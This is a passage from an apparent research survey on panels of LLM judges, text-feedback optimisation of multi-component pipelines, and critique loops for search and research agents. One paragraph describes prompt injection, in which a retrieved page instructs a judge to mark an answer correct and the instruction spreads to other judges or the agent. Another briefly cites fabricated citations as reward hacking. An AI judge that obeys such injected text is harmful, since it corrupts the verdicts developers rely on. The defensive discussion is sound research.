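Looking things up takes time, so a developer might do it only when a panel disagrees. This is risky because the judges can all accept the same false claim, as *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) shows. Zhou and Lin changed a number or a name in true statements from FEVER, a set of short factual claims. One altered claim was that the baseball player Alex Rodriguez was suspended for 169 games, when the figure in the reference was 211. Three small judges from different companies all accepted it.

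Zhou and Lin call this false consensus, and a rule triggered only by disagreement between judges cannot catch it. It happened on 58 of 300 claims with a changed number, when about 22 would be expected if the judges made mistakes independently. It happened on nine of 300 claims with a changed name, when fewer than one would be expected.

JuryProbe first tests the panel on claims that are known to be false. It labels the panel high-risk if three conditions hold:

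- the judges' misses have an average correlation above 0.15;
- false consensus is more than 1.5 times as common as independent errors would produce;
- a statistical test puts the probability of so much false consensus arising by chance below 5%.

If the panel is high-risk, the same judges recheck every claim that a majority accepted, this time with a trusted reference. Rejected claims stay rejected. If the panel passes the test, its verdicts stand without references. Risk is estimated for the whole panel rather than for each claim.

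The table shows the results on claims about numbers. Each test used 300 claims, half of them false.

| Policy | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | References needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no references | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| References when judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 140 |
| JuryProbe | 0% | 58.1% | 151 |
| References for every claim | 0% | 100% | 300 |

JuryProbe needed about half as many references as checking every claim against one. It used more model calls, however, because three judges first assess each claim without a reference. This took 900 calls, plus about 454 with references, compared with 900 when the judges have references from the start. Zhou and Lin put the price of the calls at roughly a thousandth of a cent per claim, so the saving is worthwhile only where references are expensive to obtain.

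The panel also rejected 42% of the true claims, and JuryProbe never reconsiders a rejection. That may be acceptable for a filter meant to keep out false statements, but it works badly for a critique ensemble, because each wrong rejection could become an instruction to change something correct. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) rechecks rejections instead. Its automatic checker agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, so a judge with web search re-examined the 31,980 citations the checker had flagged as fabricated or unverifiable. In a feedback loop, checking objections before the agent sees them seems at least as important as checking approvals.

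The altered FEVER claims directly contradict their references, which makes them easy to catch. Zhou and Lin therefore also used 190 false scientific claims, with the abstracts of published papers as references. Without the abstracts, a majority of the three judges accepted 40 claims, and all three accepted 10. With JuryProbe, only three claims were accepted. A panel of larger models did no better without references, accepting 44 claims, 21 of them unanimously.

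Replacing the trusted references with a simple keyword search gave a more mixed result. The search found any of the right evidence for at most 44% of the false claims, yet the panel still accepted only about 2% of them. The panel had become much stricter, and it accepted only 30% to 33% of the true claims, down from 59%. A judge that treats failure to find evidence as proof of error will seem very safe because it accepts few false claims, but it will also reject most good work.

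References can also make judges miss errors they would otherwise catch. On a set of claims that contradicted themselves, the panel accepted 1.3% of the false ones without references and 13.8% when it had references for every claim. This is a reason to leave at least one judge, perhaps the one that checks logic, without outside material.

The risk test contributed less than the references. It labelled the panel high-risk in at least eight of ten trials on six of the eight sets of claims, and in those trials JuryProbe was equivalent to checking every accepted claim. The test classified references as unnecessary in every trial on only one set, the self-contradictory claims, which Zhou and Lin had constructed for that purpose.

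### Better evidence or more judges

The scientific claims make it possible to compare the two gains directly.

| Set-up | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, claim only (average of three) | 25% | 60% |
| Majority of three, claim only | 21% | 59% |
| One judge with the abstract (average of three) | 5% | 79% |
| Majority of three, then again with the abstract | 2% | 51% |

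Using three judges instead of one lowered false acceptances by about four points. Giving a single judge the abstract lowered them by about 20 points and also led it to accept more true claims. Combining the panel and the abstract caught a few more false claims but rejected many true ones, mainly because the first vote could reject a claim before any judge saw the abstract. Zhou and Lin did not publish results for a simple majority vote with abstracts for every claim, which would have been the fairest test of the combination.

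AJ-Bench supports this on harder material, since its gains came from giving tools to a single judge. The judges in both studies only gave verdicts, and neither study tested whether an agent improves more with critiques from several judges with tools than from one.

### Would separate searches make judges more independent?

Judges that search for their own evidence might make different mistakes from one another. Zhou and Lin didn't test this, because they gave all three judges the same reference. Even so, the average correlation between the judges' misses on scientific claims fell from 0.31 to 0.11 when the judges had the abstracts. Good shared evidence removes some of the mistakes that judges make because they all lack the same knowledge. No study seems to have compared judges that search separately with judges that share one set of pages.

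A simple model gives an idea of what separate searches could gain. In the earlier example of shared evidence, 20% of cases were misleading, and each judge was right 80% of the time with sound evidence, 20% with misleading evidence and 68% overall. If two judges read the same page, the correlation between their errors is:

0.2 × 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.2)² / (0.68 × 0.32) = 0.26

Now suppose the judges search separately, and any two of them reach the same page with probability m. If their pages are otherwise unrelated, the correlation is 0.26m. Nine judges are worth 2.9 effective votes if they always read the same page, 4.4 if any two of them do so half the time, and nine if they never do.

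In practice m may be high. Judges that send similar queries to one search engine will get similar results and tend to open the first one. Even different pages can repeat the same mistake, as the Larkford blog repeated the council's old price. The model also leaves out the judges' shared reading habits, which would remain even if every judge found a different page.

An incomplete source shared by all the judges can make them miss the same errors. Shah and colleagues gave their four judges an incomplete record of technical standards. At most one of the 24 outdated citations in question got past all four judges when they had only the documents, but at least five did when they also had the record.

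Changing the record's wording from "in force" to the true statement "no replacement recorded" did not help. When the entry was labelled as an unverified note, three of the four judges caught most of what the record had made them miss. Judges raised no objection at all in most of the misses, so combining their critiques would have recovered little. When judges could report a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 citations, but the others rarely or never did.

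A retrieved page can also contain text aimed at the judge, such as an instruction to mark the answer as correct. You et al. list this kind of attack, called prompt injection, among the risks of giving judges search tools, and warn that judges can pass harmful instructions to one another through shared output. In a critique ensemble, a judge that quoted the page could also pass the instruction to the agent. Using judges from different companies offers limited protection if they all open that page.

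Developers can measure part of the problem by logging which pages each judge opens and how often two judges rely on the same page. They could then give some judges a different search engine, or require a second source that doesn't copy the first. For Larkford, one judge could start from the agent's citations while another searched the council's website without seeing the agent's answer, so its query wouldn't include the £40 figure.

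## Text feedback in systems with several components

A judge with a browser could report that a Larkford permit now costs £55, but someone still has to solve the credit-assignment problem of deciding which part of the system should act on the report. If only the component that writes the answer receives it, the current answer improves, but the system may make the same mistake on the next question about a council charge.

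Most research on this problem concerns prompts that a system will reuse. The researchers run the system on training questions with known answers, turn its failures into feedback, and rewrite each component's prompt. Their results therefore apply more directly to a developer preparing an agent's next version than to an agent revising one answer.

### Passing criticism backwards

TextGrad, the 2024 framework behind AIME, sends criticism backwards through a system. Suppose the Larkford system were a fixed pipeline with four components. A query writer turns the question into a query, a retriever returns pages, a reader takes notes on them, and an answerer writes the answer. All except the retriever are language models with their own prompts.

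question → query → pages → notes → answer → critique

As Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the method, it would work through this chain in reverse:

1. A model reads the answer and the judge's critique, and writes feedback on the answer.
2. Given that feedback, the notes and the answerer's prompt, it writes feedback on the notes and on the prompt.
3. The feedback on the notes leads to feedback on the pages and on the reader's prompt.
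4. The feedback on the pages leads to feedback on the query, and then on the query writer's prompt.
5. A further call for each prompt rewrites it in line with its feedback.

Each backward step has the same form. If a component turned x into y, the feedback F on x is:

F(x) = LLM(x, y, F(y))

When several later components use x, TextGrad collects the feedback from all of them. TextGrad calls this feedback a "textual gradient", after the numbers used to adjust each parameter of a neural network. The method needs at most one model call for each link between an input and an output. The example has seven links, counting the three prompts and the critique.

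An ensemble of six judges would enter at step 1. AIME joins the critiques before the feedback call, so the number of links stays at seven. The critiques could instead be handled the way TextGrad combines several training examples. A model would write feedback for each critique separately and the software would then join the results, which would raise the number of links to 12.

Suppose three of the six judges object to the Larkford answer. One writes that the £40 price has expired and that the council's list gives £55. Another writes that the answer doesn't mention an application fee, and the third writes that the price should come first. The table shows the feedback each component would ideally receive.

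| Component | Useful feedback | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Answerer | Put the price first | Its prompt |
| Reader | The notes left out the expiry date at the foot of the guide | Its prompt |
| Retriever | The current list of charges came third in the results | Nothing in the search engine itself |
| Query writer | Include the year, and search for application fees too | Its prompt |

The models that write the feedback, not the judges, have to derive these four messages from one joined text, and an error at the answerer's step affects the feedback for all earlier components. The original TextGrad experiments covered code, science questions, reasoning prompts, molecules and radiotherapy plans, but not a search system like this one.

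### A search engine has no prompt to rewrite

A developer normally can't change how a search engine works, so they have to use criticism of its results to change how the system calls it. *LLM-AutoDiff* (Yin and Wang, 2025) extended text feedback to components of this kind by passing it through the retriever to the query writer. The criticism "The results omit this year's charges" can then become the instruction "include the year in the query". A developer can also adjust settings such as the number of results the retriever returns.

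Repeated searches add another difficulty because several calls share one prompt. The first Larkford query should have included the year, and the second should have left out the doubtful £40. If these two comments arrive without context, it may be unclear when each applies. Yin and Wang attach a time stamp to each call and deliver the feedback in order. They also treat a component's instructions, output format and examples as separate texts, so that a complaint about format doesn't cause the search instructions to be rewritten.

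Their framework lets a developer score parts of a system by separate measures. In a system that searches twice before it answers, the developer can score the queries by whether the right documents appear near the top of the results, and the answerer by its answers. This locates many faults without passing feedback backward through the components, but someone has to know which documents are right.

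Early research on text feedback rarely included retrieval. Lee and colleagues list six methods that use text feedback to improve systems with a fixed structure, and only LLM-AutoDiff included retrieval.

### Feedback that grows or fades on the way back

The longer the chain of components, the more often a model has to restate the original criticism. *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can fail. If each step keeps everything and adds its own comments, the message becomes very long and the useful part is hard to find. Summarising at each step loses the details. In one of the paper's examples, an instruction to fix a particular undefined variable turns into advice to improve code quality.

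They measured both effects by lengthening a system that writes code from four components to as many as 20, adding intermediate steps that reformatted code or improved its documentation. TextGrad's feedback grew from about 2,000 tokens to over 32,000. With summaries, the share of components whose output improved after feedback fell from 36% to 5%. The added steps did little useful work, so a real system with 20 components might behave differently. A joined critique from six judges could make the problem start sooner, because it is usually longer than one judge's critique.

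Textual Equilibrium Propagation, or TEP, replaces the backward chain with two phases. In the free phase, each component has its own critic, which scores the component's output on qualities such as clarity, completeness and consistency, and on task-specific criteria. TEP revises the component's prompt until the scores settle. In the nudged phase, it makes small edits to each prompt to push the whole system towards correct final answers. Throughout, TEP keeps only edits that do not lower performance on a separate set of validation questions.

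Chen and colleagues tested TEP on multi-document questions from HotpotQA, using a system with a question rewriter, a retriever, an information extractor, a hint writer and an answerer. TEP reached an F1 score of 48.7, and TextGrad reached 24.9. F1 here measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

Without the nudged phase, TEP's score fell to 22.3, below the 33.9 of a system with no prompt optimisation. Local critics can apparently improve every component by its own standards while making the final answers worse. For example, a critic that rewards completeness might lead the reader to write longer notes, in which the answerer overlooks the price. Removing the free phase instead lowered the score to about 36.8, so the local critics did help once the final answers guided the edits.

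Depth doesn't explain all of TEP's advantage. Chen and colleagues also used TEP to revise answers to 200 difficult science questions, a task with only one component to improve and so no chain along which feedback could degrade. TEP reached 44.5% accuracy and TextGrad 41.0%, a difference of seven questions.

### Blaming the wrong component

Short feedback can still go to the wrong place. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TextResNet*, identify three errors, which the Larkford pipeline can illustrate:

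- The criticism never reaches the component at fault. The answerer is told to check its facts, and the query writer hears nothing about the missing year.
- A later component is told to repair an earlier one's mistake. The answerer learns to distrust prices in its notes, and starts to replace them with guesses.
- An earlier component is changed because of a later one's mistake. The notes correctly say £55, the answerer writes £50, and the query writer's good prompt is rewritten.

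In TextResNet, each component adds its contribution to a shared record instead of rewriting what it received, so the origin of a statement remains visible. When an answer is wrong, a model sorts the criticism of each component into a local part, which that component can act on, and an upstream part, which concerns its input. If the fault is purely local, the earlier component receives a stop signal, meaning its output was fine. If the fault lies entirely in the input, the later component's prompt stays as it is.

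The method also counts the local criticisms each component has received since its last revision. If component k has received ρₖ, the chance that it is revised next is:

P(k) = exp(ρₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(ρⱼ / τ)

The setting τ controls how strongly the method favours the most criticised component. With τ = 1, a component with two more local criticisms than another is about seven times as likely to be chosen.

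Huang and colleagues added the parts of TextResNet to TextGrad one at a time and measured the score on HotpotQA. The shared record raised it from 24.9 to 32.2, sorting the criticism raised it to 36.7, and the stop signals raised it to 37.7. Choosing which component to revise raised it to 46.2, the score of the full TextResNet. That choice relies on the sorted criticism, so assigning blame more accurately may help more than the gains from sorting and stop signals suggest. Even so, choosing which component to revise seems to have mattered more than keeping feedback away from components that didn't cause the error.

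The researchers tested the sorting directly by swapping the question rewriter's outputs between questions, so that later components received sensible text about the wrong subject. At the answerer, TextResNet correctly attributed the fault to the input in 96% of cases. This figure measures recall, so a method that always attributed the fault to the input would score 100%. The reported test has no matching set of sound inputs, although TextResNet did attribute more faults to the answerer itself late in training. Text about an entirely different question is also much easier to recognise than an expired price.

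Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-based Target Back-Propagation for Context Adaptation in Multi-LLM Agentic Systems*, replace critiques with examples of what each component should have produced. Given the correct answer, a model writes an input that would have led the final component to it, staying close to the actual input. The method then revises the earlier component's prompt based on the difference between this target and the component's actual output. It beat its competitors on three benchmarks, but the tested systems contained only language models, in one layer before the final component. In a system with search, a target note could also teach the reader component to report something it could not have found, such as a price of £55 when the retrieved pages mention only £40.

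### A learned reward for each component

*Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) gives each component a judge that returns a number and no critique. It trains each judge to predict how its component's output will affect the final result.

For the Larkford reader, training could start with two versions of its notes, one that gives only the £40 price and one that also records the expiry date. The system runs the answerer several times on each version and compares the average scores of the final answers. The version that leads to better answers, y⁺, should receive a higher reward r than the other, y⁻. For an input x, the training loss is:

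−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The function σ turns the difference in rewards into a value between 0 and 1, so the loss is small when the better notes get a clearly higher reward. When the system changes one component, it also updates the rewards on new examples, because notes that suited the old answerer may not suit the new one. Optimas uses the rewards to choose prompts, train models or adjust settings. It keeps a change only if the whole system improves on validation questions.

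Wu and colleagues compared the learned rewards with a conventional judge. They gave 20 examples to GPT-4o and had it score the outputs of individual components. On average over five systems, GPT-4o gave the higher score to the more useful of two outputs 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. The learned rewards did so 78.0% of the time. On HotpotQA, the figures were 50.0% for GPT-4o and 72.4% for the learned rewards.

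This is a serious problem for anyone planning to prompt a judge for each component. Two sets of notes can both look accurate and complete, yet only one may lead the answerer to the right conclusion. The test was hard, though, because both outputs came from the same component and could be very similar. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a judge that cannot rank two outputs may still notice an outright error in one of them.

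Learned rewards can reproduce the biases of the final score. In one system, the reward came to favour short outputs, and the revised prompt limited their length. Short outputs suit F1, which penalises extra words, but a user might have wanted an explanation. For an open-ended research report, the final score would come from a judge, and the judge's mistakes would carry over to every component.

### How large are the gains over TextGrad?

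The table compares the methods on the two retrieval tasks that all three papers used. In STaRK-Prime, a system searches biomedical records, and the score depends on how high it ranks the first correct record.

| Method | HotpotQA (F1) | STaRK-Prime |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 33.8 | 40.7 |
| TextGrad | 24.9 | 41.3 |
| DSPy | 44.9 | 41.4 |
| TextResNet | 46.2 | 41.8 |
| TEP | 48.7 | 42.7 |
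| Optimas | 50.5 | 50.5 |

On HotpotQA, the gains are 12 to 17 points over the unoptimised system. The gains over TextGrad are larger, at 21 to 26 points, because TextGrad made the system nine points worse. DSPy, which uses scores to search for good prompts and worked examples, gained 11 points without passing any critiques backwards. Much of the improvement may therefore come from trying changes and keeping the ones that work.

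The three comparisons also appear to rely on one set of TextGrad runs. *TextResNet* and Chen and colleagues' paper report the same TextGrad scores and error margins as *Optimas* on every shared task. The HotpotQA test contained only 100 questions. If the set-up of those runs happened to suit TextGrad badly, all three methods would look better than they should.

On STaRK-Prime, the methods that use text feedback scored within about two points of the unoptimised system, while Optimas gained nearly ten. Optimas can change more than prompts, so its lead may not come entirely from giving each component its own reward. However, one of its improvements was a prompt revision that raised the validation score from 0.49 to 0.56.

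### When wrong feedback works just as well

If text feedback behaved like a gradient, feedback based on wrong answers would lead a system in the wrong direction. Melcer, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operations. They optimized one prompt at a time and deliberately supplied incorrect answers during some of the training.

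The incorrect answers caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy on any of the three tasks. Asking a model to rewrite the prompt in one step usually worked about as well as TextGrad's sequence of separate feedback calls, which had a clear advantage only on the logic puzzles. Training for ten passes over the same 30 questions didn't make the model fit them more closely, though training with real gradients normally would. When the answers were consistently wrong, the model didn't learn them either.

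Melcer and colleagues favour the explanation that the feedback mostly teaches general habits, such as reasoning step by step or keeping to the required format. A critique can encourage those habits even if it is wrong about the question. But wrong answers may still do harm. With 30 runs per condition, each main test had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect and could easily have missed a smaller one. Leaving out the answers altogether did reduce accuracy on the logic puzzles.

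One of the best prompts for those puzzles, which ask who is telling the truth, came from a mistaken critique. The right answer is occasionally "unknown", but a critic wrongly claimed that one such puzzle had a definite solution, and the revised prompt stated that every puzzle has one. Accuracy rose because the model had been answering "unknown" far too often. Telling a search agent that every question has an answer would probably improve its results on questions that do, but also lead it to invent answers to the rest.

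These findings weaken a common argument for critique ensembles. If a system improves after six judges criticise it, that doesn't prove the critiques were correct or reached the right component. A useful control would give the system six critiques written about a different question. If it improved almost as much, the ensemble would mainly be supplying general advice.

Extra attempts could also explain some gains. In a follow-up on the logic puzzles, Melcer and colleagues generated new candidate prompts at each step and kept the best one only if it beat the current prompt on validation questions. This method clearly beat accepting every revision when there were five candidates per step, but made no significant difference when there was one. The benefit seems to have come from having more prompts to choose from. Some of AIME's gains may similarly have come from scoring the best of ten rounds.

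The results apply less well to revising a single answer. If a judge falsely claims that a Larkford permit costs £60, the answerer may copy the error, and no general habit will make up for it. The experiments also used one model and single prompts, with no tools, so they did not test whether feedback identifies the right component in a longer chain.

### Credit for a single search

Researchers who train search agents face the same problem with numerical rewards. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question several times, and training makes the choices in its better attempts more likely. A reward for the final answer gives the same credit to every search in an attempt, including useless ones. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, covers 69 papers, 40 of them at least partly about agents.

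Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, built 14,000 training questions with known evidence passages. They trained a small model with different rewards and tested it on seven sets of questions. With a reward for the final answer only, its average F1 was 51.3. Adding a bonus to the whole attempt for the share of the evidence it found raised this to 52.6. Giving this bonus to the particular query that found the evidence raised it to 54.3. The retriever never changed, so the model improved by searching better. The researchers had used these test sets while developing the method, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

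Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, measure how much the documents from each search raise the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, without needing labelled passages. This is most useful when every attempt at a question fails, because the final answers then give the model nothing to learn from, even if one attempt found a crucial page. Compared with training on final answers alone, the method raised the share of exactly correct answers by 1.0 percentage point for a model with 3 billion parameters and 4.8 points for one with 7 billion.

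Neither study used written critiques, and both needed known answers. But their results suggest that a critique of a search agent should name the query it is about, because the same information helped more when it was attached to the search that produced it.

### One ensemble at the end or a judge for each component

A developer with six judges could have them all assess the final answer or assign them to different components. A judge assigned to the Larkford reader would see the guide and the notes side by side, and could point out the missing expiry date without having to trace the fault. A judge assigned to the query writer could say that the query should include the year. Their critiques would be short and go directly to the component they concern.

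Such judges can miss faults that arise between components, like an important date that the reader records correctly but buries in a page of notes. Their feedback may also keep improving a component that was never the problem. TEP's collapse without its nudged phase and GPT-4o's near-random rankings both suggest that judges of components need some information about the final result. An ensemble at the end of the system has that information, but it depends on a chain of feedback to find the component at fault, and TextGrad's HotpotQA result shows that this chain can fail badly.

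A mixed design seems the most promising. Judges could assess the final answer with the trajectory in view, and the software could use each judge's role to decide which component gets its critique. Criticism of query quality would go to the query writer, and criticism of how the agent read a page would go to the reader. AIME loses this information when one feedback call merges all the critiques. But roles don't always correspond to components. An unsupported citation could come from the reader or the answerer, so some critiques would still need tracing. Keeping all six critiques separate along the whole Larkford chain would also take up to 42 feedback calls per round, instead of seven for a joined critique.

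None of these papers on multi-component systems reports varying the number of judges that assess the same output. TEP and Optimas have several judges, but each assesses a different component. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization* (2026) identifies which agents and which rounds of a discussion limit a group's performance. It leaves tool-using systems and consensus-based critics to future work.

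*EvoLM* (2026) varies the number of judges, though in training a single language model. The model trained with one judge scored 69.3%, while models trained with five judges scored between 66.2% and 67.7%, depending on how the judges' scores were combined. This is probably because the judges used the scale differently, so combining their scores blurred the differences between good and bad answers. The final evaluation used the same model as the original training judge, which may have favoured the single-judge version. All five judges were also very small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and they supplied scores, so the result is weak evidence about written critiques.

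## Feedback loops around search and research agents

A direct test of the question left open in 2024 would need several judges, an agent that uses a search tool, a measurement of the agent's next output after it receives the judges' critiques, and a comparison with a single judge given the same budget. No published study appears to combine all four, but several combine two or three.

Studies of judges alone measure how often they flag faulty and correct work. A feedback loop also depends on what the agent does with those flags. Suppose a share a of the answers is correct at the start of a round. The judges flag a share R of the wrong answers and a share F of the correct ones. The agent repairs a share r of the flagged wrong answers and spoils a share s of the flagged correct ones. If it leaves the other answers alone, the share of correct answers changes by:

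(1 − a)Rr − aFs

With R = 70%, F = 20%, r = 30% and s = 20%, an agent that starts at 50% gains 8.5 percentage points. With the same judges, an agent that starts at 90% loses 1.5 points because it has fewer wrong answers to repair and more correct ones to spoil.

### A verifier that searches the web

In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a feedback loop that works without an answer key. Their verifier first summarises the agent's trajectory and compares it with a list of 13 common kinds of failure. It then writes narrow questions, such as whether a given page contains a given fact, and an agent with web search answers them. A judge scores the original answer from 1 to 4. If the score is 1 or 2, the judge writes instructions for another attempt and suggests the right answer if the checks have found it.

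The researchers tested the verifier on web-browsing questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Their published rates correspond to 90 answers, of which 42 were wrong.

| Verifier | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow questions and web search | 30 of 42 | 10 of 48 |
| Web search, but no narrow questions | 20 of 42 | 3 of 48 |
| No web search | 6 of 42 | 0 of 48 |

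The full loop raised accuracy by 8% to 11% on harder parts of GAIA and by 3% to 6% on XBench-DeepSearch, though some of this gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the critiques. The loop has a search tool and returns critiques to the agent, but it uses only one verifier, so these results don't measure the effect of adding more.

### Critiques that the next answer ignores

Better judges help only if the agent acts on what they find. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, using copies of one model, gpt-oss-120b, arranged as either a pipeline or a discussion. In the pipeline, a planner breaks up the problem, an executor writes an answer, and a reviewer approves it or sends it back with advice. In the discussion, three peers share one current answer, which any of them can revise and all three must approve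 before submission.

| Measure | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Rate of repair guided by critiques | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers kept despite a false warning | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved at the first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

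The pipeline's reviewer was right more often, but its advice usually had no effect. In one run it supplied a corrected answer, and the pipeline still submitted the old one. Because the advice usually changed nothing, false warnings also did little harm to correct answers. In the formula, r and s were both low for the pipeline and higher for the discussion. A high r helps most on hard problems, where many first answers are wrong. On the easiest problems, neither arrangement beat a single agent with several attempts by more than about two points.

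Yang and colleagues tried two changes to the pipeline. When they required the executor to acknowledge each critique, it changed its answer after only 17.5% of the useful ones, and the share of problems solved fell to 82.5%. The executor could follow the instruction by acknowledging a critique and keeping its answer. When they placed the critique directly in the executor's working context, the share solved rose to 86.3%. But the executor changed its answer after 22.7% of useful critiques, a smaller share than in the original pipeline, so uptake alone can't explain the results.

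The exact rates probably don't carry over to search agents. The agents tested had no search tool, and each problem had one checkable answer. The system also learned when a submission failed, which a search agent normally would not. The first-submission figures exclude that advantage. The two arrangements differ in who can rewrite the answer and who must approve it, as well as in how agents pass on critiques. Token use also differed widely. The single agent with several attempts solved 78.8% of the problems with about 48,000 tokens each, while the pipeline used 400,000 and the discussion 616,000.

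The gap between detecting an error and acting on it seems to extend to other models. In a smaller test with Gemma 3, another model family, the overall ranking of the arrangements changed, but the pipeline's reviewer was again the more precise. Its useful critiques changed the answer 9.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% in the discussion. Developers of search agents therefore need to measure how often critiques change the answer, separately from the judges' accuracy.

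### Requested edits and lost content

Agents that write long research reports have almost the opposite problem. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five of these agents to revise their reports to address one requirement that each report had missed from an expert's list. The agents did so 90% to 94% of the time, but they also damaged or deleted content that addressed 24% to 39% of the requirements the reports had already at least partly met.

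At a loss of 30%, a report that covers 12 requirements loses between three and four of them and gains one. For the four agents that cite sources, the share of cited claims that their sources supported also fell by 4 to 27 percentage points, depending on the agent and the set of questions. Every agent covered less of the required content even when asked only to change the format, such as by adding a summary. Neither better prompts nor a separate component for revising reports solved the problem.

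The number of suggestions an agent accepts from a critic can overstate the critic's influence. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a critic raised 21 to 26 points in each run of an agent that chooses and investigates a research question. The agent adopted most of these points, which changed how it compared or measured things but never which question it chose.

### Feedback on how the agent did its research

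A request for a missing topic gives an agent no information about why it missed the topic. Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues tested a broader kind of feedback in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*. They used 50 tasks from DRACO, a collection of research questions with detailed criteria written by experts, and derived the feedback in four steps.

1. GPT-5.2 reads the report and marks each criterion as met or unmet.
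2. GPT-4.1 receives the results on facts, analysis and citations, with explanations of failures in facts and analysis. It groups successes and failures by topic. If a report mentions a topic but lacks its details, for example, the research was probably too shallow.
3. GPT-4.1 writes a message about two or three themes, stating where to dig deeper and what kind of evidence to look for. It has instructions not to repeat the criteria.
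4. The agent receives the question, its old report and the message, and does the research again.

As a control, each agent also revised its first report when told only to reflect on it. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

| Model | First report | After self-reflection | After one round of feedback | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
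| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

Self-reflection gave each agent another full attempt but barely improved results, so the first-round gains of 8 to 15 points must come mainly from the feedback. This is stronger evidence for written critiques than AIME's code experiment, which had no self-reflection control.

However, the feedback contains information that a real judge would lack. The model that wrote it could read the experts' criteria, which describe what a good report on that question contains, and the researchers scored the revised report on the same criteria. Advice to look at primary legislation can direct the agent to the missing points even if it doesn't quote the criteria. The largest gains, 16 to 30 points, were in breadth and depth of analysis. Scores for presentation, which the feedback didn't cover, changed by between −4.3 and +4.4 points. The results show what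 an agent can do with an exceptionally well-informed critic, and feedback from judges without the criteria would probably help less.

Good advice also can't supply evidence that the agent can't find. On a question about the finances of CME Group, an exchange operator, the feedback correctly recommended quarterly filings instead of annual totals. The agent found some of the figures but said a crucial one was unavailable, so every calculation that depended on it failed. It also replaced a correct income figure with a wrong one. Its score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

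Losses of this kind explain the results of the second round. After the first round of feedback, GPT-4.1 met 374 criteria that it had previously missed and lost 166 that it had met. After the second, it gained 219 and lost 281, or 24% of those it had met. When GPT-4.1 rewrote the second report, it kept 27% of the report's cited pages and 1.8% of its five-word sequences. DeepSeek V4 Flash kept 54% of its citations and 27% of its five-word sequences, and lost only 9% of the criteria it had met. By then it was reading four million tokens per report, 1.6 times as many as for its first.

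For GPT-4.1, the reports that improved in the second round had an average score of 44.7 before it, and those that got worse had an average of 66.2. Sabharwal and colleagues conclude that another rewrite helps mainly when much is still missing, which fits the formula at the start of this section. Chance may explain some of the pattern, since reports that score high by luck tend to score lower next time.

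How critiques are grouped may matter as much as their content. Chen and colleagues tested the same research software, running mostly on GPT-4.1-mini, and found that its coverage fell by 5 to 12 points after a request about one requirement. Sabharwal and colleagues found that the model gained 15 points after feedback on several themes at once. The tasks and scoring differed, so the comparison is only a hint, but risking old content in a rewrite is easier to justify when the rewrite addresses many faults. This favours collecting critiques from several judges before the agent revises.

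Criticising each step before it happens is another way to avoid damaging a finished report. In *Co-ReAct* (2026), a verifier checks every proposed tool call against criteria written for that point in the search, and returns feedback if the call falls short. The criteria must be good, because criteria from an untrained model could misdirect the search and make the results worse.

### Six reviewers compared with one

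*Discuss More, Comment Less* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoundtableReview, the system most like AIME among these studies. The system reviews AI-written scientific papers, using one model, GLM-5.2, to play six reviewers. Each reviewer has its own main criterion and place to search. The academic reviewers search for survey papers, recent research and work from other fields, while the industry reviewers search policy documents, patents and software repositories.

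Unlike in AIME, most comments never reach the writer. Each reviewer first writes up to three comments alone. The reviewers then criticise one another's comments, and the software drops any that at least three of the other five oppose. Reviewers can revise or withdraw their remaining comments before a weighted vote, and a chair merges those that pass into three to six recommendations. Every reviewer must disagree with at least three comments, however good they are, so the process could discard a sound objection that only one reviewer understood.

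Two automated systems, ARIS and PaperOrchestra, each wrote 40 papers from supplied ideas and experiment logs, then revised them after review. Zhou and colleagues compared these revisions with revisions made after a review by GLM-5.2 alone. The table shows the percentage of the time three AI judges preferred each kind of revision overall.

| Writing system | Judge | One reviewer | Tie | Six reviewers |
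|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIS | Claude Fable 5 | 42.5 | 15.0 | 42.5 |
| ARIS | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.0 | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| ARIS | Qwen3.8 Max | 50.0 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| PaperOrchestra | Claude Fable 5 | 42.5 | 20.0 | 37.5 |
| PaperOrchestra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| PaperOrchestra | Qwen3.8 Max | 17.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |

Six reviewers therefore had no consistent advantage over one. Three human raters did prefer the six-reviewer versions of the ARIS papers in 77.8% of comparisons, and the single-reviewer versions in 11.1%. But they compared only six papers, and their agreement was barely above chance, at 0.087 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

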